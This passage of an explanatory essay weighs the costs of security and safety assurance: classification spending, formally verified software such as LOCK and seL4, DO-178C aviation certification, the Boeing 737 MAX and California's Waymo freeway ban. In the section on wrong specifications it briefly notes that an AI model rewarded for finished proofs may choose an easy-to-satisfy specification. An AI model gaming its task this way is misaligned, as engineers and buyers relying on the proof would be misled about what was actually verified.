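The break-even rule can still justify heavy spending. If the whole system cut the yearly chance of a disastrous leak by five percentage points, the $18.39 billion would be worth spending if such a leak would cost the country more than about $368 billion. A leak that changed the outcome of a war could conceivably cost that much. But most critics argue that agencies could spend less and share more without losing much protection, not that secrecy should be abolished. The total cost is not enough to determine whether they are right.

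Much of that argument concerns overclassification, which means marking information secret when it does not need to be, or at a higher level than it needs. Official figures from 2017 can make it look rare or common. The Information Security Oversight Office inspected 1,006 classified documents at ten agencies and found that only 4% were overclassified, although 64% had some error in their markings. Agencies received 721 formal challenges to classification decisions and reversed 8% in whole or in part. But a panel drawn from several agencies, which decided appeals over 338 documents, released 58% in full and another 35% in part.

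These numbers come from different groups of documents. People appeal over records they expect the government to release, often old ones, so the 93% success rate is weak evidence about a typical new document. The 4% figure is probably too low, because an inspector can confirm that a document follows its agency's written guide without asking whether the guide is too strict. Challenges are also rare where secrecy is greatest. The six largest intelligence agencies reported three challenges in 2017, while the Defense Department reported 677.

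Keeping too much secret can be dangerous. According to POGO, a group that campaigns for government accountability, the 9/11 Commission found that overclassification was one of the main reasons agencies failed to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001. In early 2000 the CIA learned that one of the future hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had an American visa, but it did not put him on a watchlist until August 2001. Separate networks and classification rules were only part of the cause of such failures. Human error and legal limits on sharing information with criminal investigators also contributed.

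Agencies then opened more of their databases to each other, which created a different weakness. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents, including diplomatic cables from around the world that she could read partly because of the push to share. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, took top-secret files in 2013, and the airman Jack Teixeira posted secret documents in an online chat group a decade later. All three had clearances and legitimate access. Cutting a network off from the internet does little to stop someone who is already allowed to use it. Limiting what each person can see would help, but would also bring back some of the barriers that agencies removed after 2001.

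Some agencies have also neglected protections that are cheaper than steel rooms, so the government is probably not getting the most security for its money. In 2017 the Information Security Oversight Office examined classified computer systems at four agencies and found that two had not finished adding a second login check, beyond a password, on their secret networks. In April 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the oversight of contractors that hold classified information. According to k4i's summary of the audit, by September 2025 officials had closed about 70% of the violations that could expose secrets, and the rest had been open for an average of 101 days.

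### Secrecy that protects officials

Government spending on security also buys secrecy, which can hide waste, mistakes and illegal conduct. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026, argues that both Democratic and Republican administrations have exploited secrecy. If officials benefit privately from it, the added security could be worth much less to governments than their spending suggests.

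Starting in 2006, several intelligence agencies followed the CIA in classifying their estimates of what secrecy cost them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An enemy might learn something from a detailed security budget, but very little from one total for all the agencies. By fiscal 2016 the government was publishing such a total, $2.38 billion, as ClearanceJobs reported, which suggests that the earlier secrecy was not essential.

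Even honest officials have reason to classify too much. Like the regulators who were slow to lift network separation, they risk more by allowing a leak than by being too cautious. Other people also pay to store, guard and eventually review what they mark secret. In 2017 agencies classified material about 49 million times based on existing secrets or guides. They spent $103 million on declassification, less than 0.6% of the total, even though releasing old records would reduce the amount they had to protect.

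Agencies did not have to budget for classification separately either. The Information Security Oversight Office recommended that they give it a separate line in their budget requests, partly so that senior officials would see what it cost. Without that line, a department can spend billions on secrecy and nobody has to decide whether some of that money would be better spent on something else.

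## The cost and uptake of formally verified software

Agencies run a separate network for each level of secrecy partly because they do not trust one computer to keep the levels apart. From the late 1960s the US military looked for "multilevel secure" computers, which it could trust to hold top-secret files while also serving people cleared only for less sensitive work. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) reports that in 1972 a panel advising the Air Force put the cost of not having such machines at $100 million a year.

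Buyers had personal reasons to want strong evidence that the machines worked. In *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, Smith (2001) recalls hearing defence officials call them "felony boxes" because anyone who set up a system that leaked secrets faced serious legal penalties. Few customers could have been better placed to pay for a mathematical proof of security, and for much of the 1980s the government told computer makers that it would pay for one.

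### The Orange Book and its top grade

In August 1983 a new computer security center inside the National Security Agency published criteria for grading commercial products, and these soon became known as the Orange Book. At grade C2, a system let users decide who could read their files and logged what they did. From B1 upwards, it also had to enforce classification labels that no user could override. A program doing secret work could read an unclassified file but not write to one, so a malicious program could not copy secret text where anyone could read it.

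The top grade, A1, required developers to write a mathematical model of the security policy and a formal description of the system's design, and then prove that the two were consistent. Early drafts included a higher grade, A2, that would have extended the proof to the program itself, but the tools of the time could not verify programs that large.

Officials expected computer makers to start at C2, move on to B1, which staff called "training wheels", and then build the systems that mattered, at B2 and above. Lipner's yearly counts total 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998.

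| Grade | Completed evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|
| C1 | 1 |
| C2 | 32 |
| B1 | 28 |
| B2 | 6 |
| B3 | 5 |
| A1 (requires proof) | 4 |

Some products appear several times because their makers submitted new versions. Smith adds that none of the A1 systems found a market beyond a narrow, defence-oriented community. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first to reach A1, sold fewer than 30 copies in its original version and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, the grade below, and the company dropped the formal work.

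Government agencies were the natural customers for formally verified systems, but they mostly did not buy them. Their requests for proposals often called for strong security, but officials later weakened or waived the requirement. A system with a high security rating was expensive, and its evaluation could take so long that ordinary products had overtaken it by the time it went on sale. Blacker, a set of devices for protecting a military network, spent five years in evaluation before receiving its A1 rating in 1991. Agencies could also keep using separate networks, which were clumsy but already worked.

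The sales figures cannot separate demand for proof from demand for labels, because the Orange Book made buyers take proof together with features that many disliked. Nobody could buy a simple system with a high degree of proof. Lipner reports that when the Naval Research Laboratory tried the label rules on military email, the system was almost unusable. Designers could make such systems practical by exempting some trusted programs from the rules, but the exemptions weakened the mathematical argument. Banks cared more about unauthorized changes to their data than about leaks, and had no use for military labels.

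In 1987 the government set a less demanding requirement. Under a policy promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92", agencies had to use C2 systems for national security information. Most computer makers were already having their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so an agency could comply by buying what it would have bought anyway. The policy increased the number of evaluated products, but it is very weak evidence that agencies were willing to pay more for security.

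Lipner concludes that the scheme did more harm than good, although it made computer makers more aware of security. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began exposing faults in commercial software, and evaluated products fared no better than others. In 2014, the American successor to the evaluation center decided that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

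### Digital's cancelled VAX kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation came closest to putting an A1 system into the mainstream. Its VAX minicomputers were widely used, and the company wanted a security kernel that would let a single VAX handle work at several levels of secrecy. The project began in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984. Customers began testing the full system in late 1989, and its developers were confident that it could earn an A1 rating. Digital cancelled it in 1990 without selling it.

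The long development caused much of the damage. By 1989, the VAX model that the kernel ran on was near the end of its life, and was slow and expensive compared with the company's newer machines. The delay therefore added a speed penalty to whatever slowdown the kernel's own checks caused. The developers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of linking office computers, in order to finish sooner, and the customers who tested the system complained. Many users had meanwhile moved from shared minicomputers to desktop workstations.

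American export controls would have made the kernel hard to sell even to close allies. Digital planned to fix the other problems but did not believe that sales would ever cover the cost.

Lipner was the manager responsible for the cancellation, so his claim that the market was too small is also a defence of his own decision, and some of his colleagues thought there were enough buyers. SCOMP's sales support his claim. The cancellation is still weak evidence about the cost of formal proof alone, because Digital's team never finished the formal description of the design. A fully tested kernel without formal proof would also have run on old hardware, lacked networking and faced export restrictions.

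### The labour records of LOCK

Much better cost records exist for LOCK, another A1-style system. Honeywell and then Secure Computing built it between 1987 and 1992, at a cost to the US government of about $23 million. Federal contract rules required the developers to log their hours against more than 300 tasks, and Smith, who worked at Secure Computing, sorted the logs to find what the extra assurance had cost.

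Writing the formal descriptions, proving that they agreed and comparing them with the code took 37,581 hours. This work added 58% to the cost of developing the security-critical software. Together with extra checks on the encryption equipment, it added 26% to the total cost of the software work. Smith thinks 58% is somewhat too high, because the records did not let him assign a share of the general design and testing work to the critical software.

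LOCK ran at about 97% of the speed of the manufacturer's ordinary Unix system, well above the government's target of 80%. But LOCK used a second computer for all its security decisions, while the ordinary system ran on a single processor, so some of the performance penalty was replaced by the cost of extra hardware.

The formal work found 68% of the flaws detected in LOCK's critical security mechanisms. It seemed less useful when the company turned LOCK into a working product, the Standard Mail Guard, which passes email between military networks of different classification. Formal methods could have caught only 14% of the flaws detected in that project. The proofs concerned secrecy, but a mail system can also crash or lose messages, and the company found those faults through ordinary testing.

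LOCK never completed an A1 evaluation. Secure Computing, a new and struggling company, could not risk evaluators demanding expensive revisions to documents it had already written, and its customers did not need the certificate enough for anyone to pay for it. The company gave them the documents instead, and they relied on these and on independent testing when they approved the mail guard for classified use.

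### What seL4's developers proved

LOCK's developers proved properties of a design but had to trust that the program matched it. In 2009, the team behind the seL4 microkernel proved that their program matched its specification. Klein explains in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* that they first proved that a detailed, executable design did only what the abstract specification allowed, and then that the C code did only what the design allowed. Any limit proved on what the specification allows, such as which programs can reach which memory, therefore also holds for the code.

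The proof rules out several familiar kinds of bug, including the buffer overflows behind many attacks on commercial software. But it relied on the assumptions that the compiler translated the C code correctly, the hardware worked as documented, and about 1,200 lines of assembly and start-up code were correct. The later machine-code proof removed the need to trust the compiler.

Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* lists 8,700 lines of C in the kernel, of which the proof covered 7,500. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages, which people wrote by hand and a computer checked. The team found 160 bugs in the C code, 144 of them during verification. Even this small, carefully designed program had many bugs, though verification would have found fewer if the developers had first tested the kernel as heavily as a commercial product.

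Klein attributes 12 person-years to the kernel proof itself, which comes to almost three hours for each verified line if a person-year is 1,800 hours. LOCK's formal work took about a third of an hour per line. Proving properties of the kernel's code therefore took roughly nine times as much labour per line as proving properties of LOCK's design.

### Five prices for a line of code

Published figures for the cost of seL4 differ by a factor of three because they include different things.

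| Cost per line | What it includes |
|---|---|
| about $700 | all 25 person-years of the verification project, with tools, proof libraries and abandoned attempts |
| under $400 | designing, writing and proving the kernel, without reusable tools and libraries |
| under $350 | the 12 person-years spent on the kernel proof |
| about $230 | Klein's estimate for the same team to verify a similar kernel with the tools it now has |
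| about $1,000 | designing, building, testing and certifying a rival high-assurance kernel |

Klein's three figures, $700, $350 and $230, are consistent if a person-year costs about $250,000. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 team, gives the figure of under $400. The range of $200–400 that people sometimes quote fits the three figures that exclude the tools ($230, $350 and under $400). That range is right for a team that already has the tools, while $700 is closer to what the first such project had to spend.

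seL4 looks cheap next to the industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line. According to the blog post, that figure began about ten years earlier as Green Hills' estimate for its own microkernel. It also includes evaluation and certification, which the seL4 figures do not. Klein concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair, but argues that proof is the most expensive part of a high-grade evaluation. A customer who needs an official certificate would have to pay for that too, and so would save less than $600 a line.

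Pistachio, an unverified microkernel that a similar university group had built a few years earlier, is a more useful comparison for the performance penalty. The seL4 team says Pistachio cost between a third and a half as much as seL4, or roughly $130–200 a line. Over 8,700 lines, the difference is around $2 million. The true gap is probably smaller, because Pistachio's figure leaves out years of later bug-fixing.

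A maker that sells a million devices could recover $2 million by adding $2 to the price of each. If it sold only 30, as happened with SCOMP, it would have to add about $67,000 to each. Verification therefore suits products with very large sales or customers who would lose heavily from a failure. The A1 systems had demanding customers, but too few to spread the cost across.

### Small programs and missing features

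Users of seL4 mainly gave up features rather than speed. Its developers designed it to run within 10% of the speed of the fast, unverified kernel it descended from, which is about the largest slowdown that commercial software makers tolerate. The original proof covered only the version for a single ARM processor. The version for Intel-type machines could use several processors at once, but it had no proof.

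A microkernel also does very little by itself, so users still need file systems, network software and applications. In the seL4 team's experience, the effort of verifying a program grows roughly with the square of its size, so a million-line program built like seL4 would take about 160,000 person-years. Klein expected ordinary applications to be easier, because their parts depend less on each other than a kernel's do, but he considered full proofs of systems with millions of lines infeasible.

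His alternative is to arrange a system so that most of it cannot do harm. He describes a device that would let an analyst use one terminal for two classified networks, one at a time, without information passing between them. Each connection runs through its own copy of Linux, which has about a million lines of unverified code. When the analyst switches networks, a 2,000-line manager program destroys the old copy, wipes the network cards and starts a new copy. Linux can contain bugs or even malicious code, because no copy ever has access to both networks. Only the kernel and the manager have to be correct. The analyst waits a second or two at each switch, which is far less trouble than using two computers.

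The team also tried to reduce the work of writing proofs with Cogent, a programming language whose compiler produces C code and a proof that the translation is correct. Verifying parts of a file system written in Cogent took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. The file systems moved data as fast as hand-written ones but used about twice as much processor time. Commercial software makers usually refuse overhead that large. The blog post's author saw the overhead as a compiler fault to be fixed.

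### Where verified software is in use

The most widely used verified software consists of small components inside ordinary products. Mozilla put verified encryption code into its Firefox browser in 2017, and Google's Chrome uses some too. Both companies already had to maintain such code, and a single arithmetic mistake in it could expose the traffic of hundreds of millions of people. The mathematics of an encryption method is precise and rarely changes, so a specification is easy to write and the proof lasts. The verified routines were also at least as fast as the ones they replaced, and most users never knew about the change.

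Amazon's cloud business similarly spent four years building a verified replacement for the program that decides whether to allow each request to its services. The replacement went into use in 2024 and ran faster than the old program. Engineers can make bolder improvements to a program when a proof will reveal any change in its behaviour. Amazon itself would also suffer badly if the program let strangers read customers' data.

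CompCert, a verified compiler for C, has had narrower success. Some makers of safety-critical equipment use it because errors introduced by a compiler are very hard to find by inspecting the source code. The best ordinary compilers are free and usually produce somewhat faster code, and most programmers have stayed with them.

Military interest in seL4 has come largely through research programmes. Boeing engineers put it on an unmanned helicopter, the Little Bird, under a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Professional attackers who were given control of one part of the onboard software could not break out and interfere with the flight. That was a good test of the idea behind Klein's device, but a publicly funded trial does not show that an air force would pay for the same protection across a whole fleet.

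These users differ in wealth and purpose, but the verified part was always small, and most of them would have suffered much of the damage from a failure themselves. Browser makers and Amazon did not have to give up speed, so their choices show that large companies will spend more on development to get assurance, but not that customers will accept a worse product for it.

### If AI writes the proofs

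Formally verifying software is still slow. A specialist in the 1980s could verify perhaps two to six lines of code a day. The seL4 team managed about three per person, counting only the 12 person-years spent on the kernel proof, although they proved much more about each line. AI models have recently become far better at writing computer-checked proofs. The work suits them unusually well because the checker accepts only valid steps, so an engineer can use a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it or reading the proof, even if it is 200,000 lines long.

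The seL4 figures allow a rough estimate of what this could save. The kernel cost up to $400 a line, including up to $350 for the proof, and both figures are upper limits. If AI did nine tenths of the proof work at negligible cost, the total would fall to about $85 a line, less than the estimate for unverified Pistachio. AI is also making ordinary programming cheaper, as the 11-day rewrite of Bun showed, so the relative cost of verification will fall only if proofs get cheaper faster than code does.

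Cheaper proofs would not have made the Orange Book a success. Formal work took 18% of the hours spent on LOCK's software, so most of those hours would have remained even without it. The VAX kernel would still have lacked an Ethernet connection and an export licence, and banks would still have found military labels unattractive.

Faster evaluation might have helped more. Commercial products change constantly, and in the 1980s a maker could be three or four versions ahead by the time evaluators had finished with one. Proofs also have to be updated when the code changes. By 2015 the proof files for seL4 had grown to around 500,000 lines as the team added features and proved more about the kernel. If an AI can repair a proof overnight whenever a programmer changes the code, a company can keep its product both current and verified.

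Buyers might also find it easier to recognize good software, because they can run the proof checker instead of relying on the seller's word or on a laboratory that the seller pays. Klein similarly says that certification authorities would need to examine only the specification and the assumptions about the programming language and machine. Easier checking could matter as much as the lower cost. But someone would still have to read the specification, and few buyers know how.

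### Wrong specifications and faulty hardware

In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory argued that a computer could satisfy the central theorem of the Orange Book's preferred security model and still let anyone read everything on it. His imaginary computer responded to any request by lowering every file and user to the lowest level of secrecy. Defenders of the model disputed whether his reading was fair, but any specification can permit something its writers would never have wanted.

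AI could make this mistake more common. Rewarding a model for finished proofs encourages it to choose a specification that is easy to satisfy, and a tired reviewer can overlook a missing condition in a long formal document. Engineers can reduce the risk by writing the specification themselves and forbidding the AI to change it, but writing it then becomes the slow and expensive part.

Hardware is the other weak point. Meltdown and Spectre exploited processor behaviour that seL4's proofs did not cover. The proofs remained valid, but a program on an affected processor could still have obtained data it was not supposed to access. Similarly, when researchers tested C compilers with randomly generated programs, they found hundreds of bugs in ordinary compilers and only a few in CompCert, all in parts that its developers had not verified.

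## The price of certifying safety-critical software and aircraft

Few customers ever bought formally verified software, but aircraft makers cannot sell an airliner without extensive evidence that its software works. Regulators in the United States, Europe and Canada accept the DO-178C standard as a way of providing that evidence. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows other methods, but nearly all makers of commercial aircraft electronics use DO-178C.

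### What each level adds

Safety engineers work out what would happen to the aircraft if a system failed, and the level is based on the worst outcome rather than the developers' choice.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to some people aboard, or a badly overloaded crew | 69 | 18 |
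| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work, or a change of route | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

At level D, developers write down what the software must do, test the finished program against each requirement and keep control of every version. Level C adds low-level requirements, which describe each part of the program in enough detail for a programmer to write it. Tracing each requirement to its code and tests reveals unimplemented requirements and code that no requirement calls for.

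From level C upwards, developers must also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program their tests exercise. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists the coverage required for each level. Suppose a program should open the thrust reversers, which help an aircraft brake, only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, but the programmer types "or" instead of "and". The reversers could then open in flight.

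- Level C requires tests that run every statement. One test with the wheels down and the lever pulled does this, and the faulty program passes.
- Level B also requires every decision to come out both ways. The developers add a test in the air with the lever untouched. The reversers stay shut, as they should, and the program passes again.
- Level A requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome by itself, which engineers call modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. The developers now have to try the lever alone and the wheels alone. The reversers open both times, which reveals the mistake.

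Only level A makes those cases compulsory, though a good tester might have tried them anyway. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 such tests, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations. Level A developers must also check any machine code added by the compiler that matches nothing in the source program.

The last column of the table concerns independence, which means that the person who checks a piece of work did not produce it. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but 12 more that require independence.

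Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reconstructed DO-178C's reasoning for the FAA and found that the standard rarely explains why the objectives for each level are sufficient. They also point out that it depends on a separate safety assessment. If engineers set the level too low, dangerous errors are more likely to slip through. If they write a dangerous requirement, developers who follow DO-178C will implement it correctly. seL4's proofs have the same limitation.

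### Six times the work at level A

A cost study for Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, estimated how many lines of code a developer completes per day at each level. The figures come from industry experience with DO-178B, the previous edition. At level A the midpoint is 7.5 lines, so 100,000 lines would take one developer 13,333 working days, or about 61 years at 220 working days a year.

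| Level | Lines per day | Person-years for 100,000 lines, at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3–12 | 61 |
| B | 8–20 | 32 |
| C | 15–40 | 17 |
| D | 25–64 | 10 |

The level A program could take 38 to 152 person-years, though other models in the same study gave lower estimates. If a person-year costs $250,000, the midpoint for level A comes to about $150 a line, well below seL4's cost per line.

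Consultants give much smaller figures. Hilderman, in *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, estimates that level D costs 15% more than ordinary software, level C costs 35% more than D, and level A costs only slightly more than B. He says the standard raises initial software costs by 25–40% overall. His firm, AFuzion, sells DO-178C consulting and training, so it gains if newcomers believe they can afford to comply. His numbers are also inconsistent, because adding 15% and then 35% makes level C about 55% more expensive than ordinary software, which is above his overall range.

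Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Hilderman compares certified software with financial or consumer software from firms that already plan, review and document their work fairly carefully. A less disciplined firm would have to change much more. The Eurocontrol figures include no uncertified baseline, so the sixfold difference is between the most and least demanding levels that require evidence.

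The two sources also differ on where the big increases come. In the Eurocontrol figures, the work nearly doubles from level C to B and again from B to A. Hilderman thinks the largest step is from D to C, where the number of objectives more than doubles. He argues that tests of the detailed requirements already exercise 80–90% of the branches that level B developers must cover. He also says that most of the extra reliability at level A must come from duplicate hardware, which greatly raises the product's price. His estimate for level A therefore leaves out a large part of the penalty.

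Wölfl, Siegmund and colleagues, who worked on the NH90 military helicopter, report that its legally binding approval process accounted for most of the effort and cost of developing its software. If "most" means more than half, approval more than doubled the total cost. They were proposing a way to reduce that cost, which gave them a reason to stress it, but two of them worked for Airbus Helicopters and were well placed to know. Their account is hard to reconcile with an increase of 25–40%. Measuring the increase reliably would require building the same program twice, with and without certification.

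### Old processors in aircraft and spacecraft

Designers of certified systems also give up computing power. Most modern processors have several cores, which work on different tasks at the same time but share memory and the connections to it. When two cores need the memory at once, one has to wait. A flight computer has to finish certain tasks before a deadline every time, not just on average, so its designers must plan for the longest possible wait.

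If a task takes 10 milliseconds on a core working alone but could take 30 when the other three cores are busy, designers have to reserve 30 milliseconds for it. If every task slows down this much, each core can guarantee only a third of its normal work, and all four together can guarantee only a third more than one core alone. If the worst case were 40 milliseconds, the extra cores would add nothing. Some developers have switched off all but one core.

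Regulators were slow to approve an alternative. Dual-core processors reached desktop computers in 2005, but certification authorities first published a common position on multicore processors in 2014, and it covered only those with two active cores. LDRA's *DO-178C Technical Briefing* now recommends that developers use AMC 20-193, published in Europe in 2022, and AC 20-193, published in the United States in 2024. Manufacturers that waited for this guidance were almost two decades behind desktop computer makers. A late response from a flight computer would still be dangerous without a rule against it, though.

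Spacecraft computers lag even further. Radiation in space can flip a stored bit or destroy a chip, so space agencies use processors that manufacturers have hardened against it. These sell in tiny numbers and take years to develop and test. The main processor in the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, runs at up to 200 megahertz. It is a hardened version of the chip in Apple's 1998 iMac, which ran at 233 megahertz.

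Perseverance carried a small helicopter, Ingenuity, whose main processor was a commercial smartphone chip with four cores running at about 2.3 gigahertz. NASA accepted a clock speed less than a tenth as fast for the rover itself. The rover cost about $2.7 billion and had to work for years, while the helicopter cost about $85 million and NASA planned at most five flights for it. This fits the break-even rule, since the probability of radiation damage was similar for both but losing the rover would have cost some 30 times more.

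Ingenuity made 72 flights, which suggests that engineers can sometimes get by with much less hardening, though one success does not show that a phone chip would have been safe enough for the rover. No law required NASA to use the slower chip, so NASA chose this penalty, within the limits of what hardened processors could do at the time. It would still like to eliminate the penalty, and in 2022 it hired the chipmaker Microchip to develop a space processor with at least 100 times the computing capacity.

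### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers accept some safety costs less readily. In 2011 Boeing decided to update its best-selling jet, the 737, to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. Many airlines already flew older 737s. If their pilots could switch to the new 737 MAX after a short computer-based course, the airlines would save money on simulator sessions and pilots would spend less time away from work.

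Avoiding simulator training became a design objective for the MAX, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which followed an 18-month investigation. In a passage that AirInsight quotes, the committee describes a December 2011 contract under which Boeing had to cut the price of each MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training.

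The MAX had larger engines than the older 737, mounted further forward on the wing, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down, so that the aircraft would handle like the older 737. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. Hours after the FAA approved that redesign, Boeing asked it to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

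The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", two steps below catastrophic. In choosing that rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem. Federal guidance allows them four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot took more than ten in a simulator in 2012. HeraldNet's *Panel blasts Boeing, FAA for ‘horrific culmination’ of failures* reports that four Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorized to act on its behalf knew about the slow response. The committee found no evidence that they told the FAA.

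MCAS also relied on a single sensor that measures the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018, a faulty reading led MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air flight repeatedly until it crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) gives the dates and death tolls.

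Democratic staff wrote the House report and had political reasons to criticize both Boeing and the FAA. But Indonesia's accident investigators had already identified the single sensor and the missing guidance for pilots among the causes of the first crash. In January 2021, Boeing admitted to the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided on training. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

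Boeing's settlement with the Justice Department set the criminal fine at $243.6 million, based on Boeing's own estimate of the cost of the simulator training it had avoided. By January 2020, Boeing had estimated the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion, about 75 times as much. On those figures, it should have accepted simulator training and full disclosure of MCAS even if they reduced the chance of such a disaster by only 1.4 percentage points.

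The disaster was therefore terrible for Boeing's shareholders as well as for the victims. Boeing's own expected loss should have been enough to change its decision, so harm to others cannot fully explain it. Boeing seems to have badly underestimated the probability of a crash. The saving on training was certain and written into a contract, while the danger depended on an assumption about pilots that few people at the company had reason to challenge. An employee whose job was to keep training short also stood to lose much more from raising the problem than from staying quiet.

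The FAA required more training when a new model differed more from the old one, and it depended on Boeing to describe the differences. Boeing could therefore reduce its costs by making the aircraft more alike or by telling the FAA less about how they differed, and it did both. In January 2020, with the fleet still grounded, Boeing finally agreed to support simulator training before pilots flew the MAX again, as Business Traveler USA's *Congressional Report on 737 MAX Mismanagement Released* notes. Security evaluations have the same conflict of interest when the seller pays the laboratory.

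### California bars Waymo from its freeways

Regulators can act before anyone dies if they learn of a problem in time. On November 5, 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 in California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" because of repeated entries into construction zones, including similar incidents in May, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

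Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere else. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five of the company's 13 operating areas as having offered freeway rides. Two are in California, so the pauses in the other three, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, went beyond what the department could order.

Waymo seems to have chosen the penalty of those three pauses, though it had other reasons to accept it. Regulators elsewhere could have imposed their own bans, and a crash in a construction zone in Phoenix would have looked far worse after California's warning. Waymo also kept most of its business because its cars still carried passengers on city streets, and it continued freeway tests with trained staff at the wheel.

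Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already stopped freeway rides on its own in May 2026, told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times, and resumed the service later that year. The November incidents suggest that it resumed too soon. Under the ban, Waymo cannot resume freeway rides in California until it satisfies the department that its fixes work.

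The ban may also make some passengers less safe. Waymo says its cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that advantage holds on freeways, some passengers will switch to more dangerous human-driven cars. But the figure is an average over all of Waymo's driverless miles, so it is weak evidence about freeway safety and cannot show how the cars would behave around construction workers standing in the road. The department put the danger to those workers first, and it does not lose fares while the cars stay off the freeway.

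### What firms would do without the rule

Certification is mandatory, so compliance is almost no evidence of how much a firm values safety. It is more useful to know what firms would do if they could keep selling without it. Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues (1999), in *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification*, asked people who developed or approved aviation software how much effort their companies would put into several practices if DO-178B did not require them, and 300 people replied.

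| Practice | Called its cost substantial or worse | Called it somewhat or extremely valuable | Would do as much or almost as much without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance | 32% | 57–79%, depending on the objective | 73% |
| Tracing requirements | 55% | 87% | 66% |
| Independent checks | 48% | 82% | 59% |
| MC/DC (level A developers only) | 75% | 48% | 24% |

Most companies would apparently have kept doing most of the work without the requirement. The requirement mattered most for MC/DC, which respondents found the most expensive and least useful practice. Almost half of the level A developers thought it had some real value, but 71% expected their companies to do substantially less of it, or none, if it were not required. Under the break-even rule, they valued it at more than zero but less than its cost.

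Their companies might have been wrong to drop MC/DC. Of the 116 respondents who had found errors with it, 21 said that some were safety-critical. One said such errors were rare but the hardest to find. A company that judged MC/DC by how often it found errors would have underrated it.

These answers show what people said, not what they did, and they come mainly from engineers, who may value careful engineering more than the executives who set budgets do. Hayhurst and colleagues also could not draw a random sample, because no list of aviation software developers existed. Better tools have probably made MC/DC cheaper since 1999, so more companies might keep it today. Even though MC/DC was mandatory at the time, thirteen people with level A experience reported that they did not do it at all.

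Firms' behaviour is stronger evidence of their reluctance to certify. For years the software standard did not apply to functions built into electronic hardware. Hilderman reports that developers moved functions from software into hardware to avoid certification, until regulators applied a matching standard, DO-254, to the hardware. Moving the functions did not change the danger to passengers, so those developers evidently thought the extra evidence required for certification was worth less than it cost them.

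A common explanation for why firms accept certification is that their rivals must do it too. The European version of DO-178C has identical content, so Airbus can't gain an advantage over Boeing by following a looser software standard. But firms can still resent a cost that their rivals share, as South Korea's banks did. The FAA commissioned the survey after numerous complaints that certification took too much time and money. Firms also compete over whatever the common rule leaves open. Boeing and Airbus both had to certify their aircraft, but the amount of pilot training could differ, and Boeing used that difference to win orders.

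Public accident records help too. Independent investigators publish detailed reports on air crashes, and regulators can ground an entire fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX for about 20 months. A software maker whose product lets in a hacker rarely faces anything comparable. But crashes caused by software are too rare for airlines to use in comparing two suppliers' code, so airlines have to rely on the certificate, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to want a credible one.

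Liability moves a loss onto one party, which can make another less careful. In 1994 the US Congress barred most lawsuits against the makers of small planes once a plane was 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that planes became less likely to have an accident after they passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. This does not show that liability makes manufacturers careless, since they had designed those planes long before. Insurance has a similar weakness, because an insurer that cannot recognize careful manufacturers cannot reward them with lower premiums and merely takes over part of the loss.

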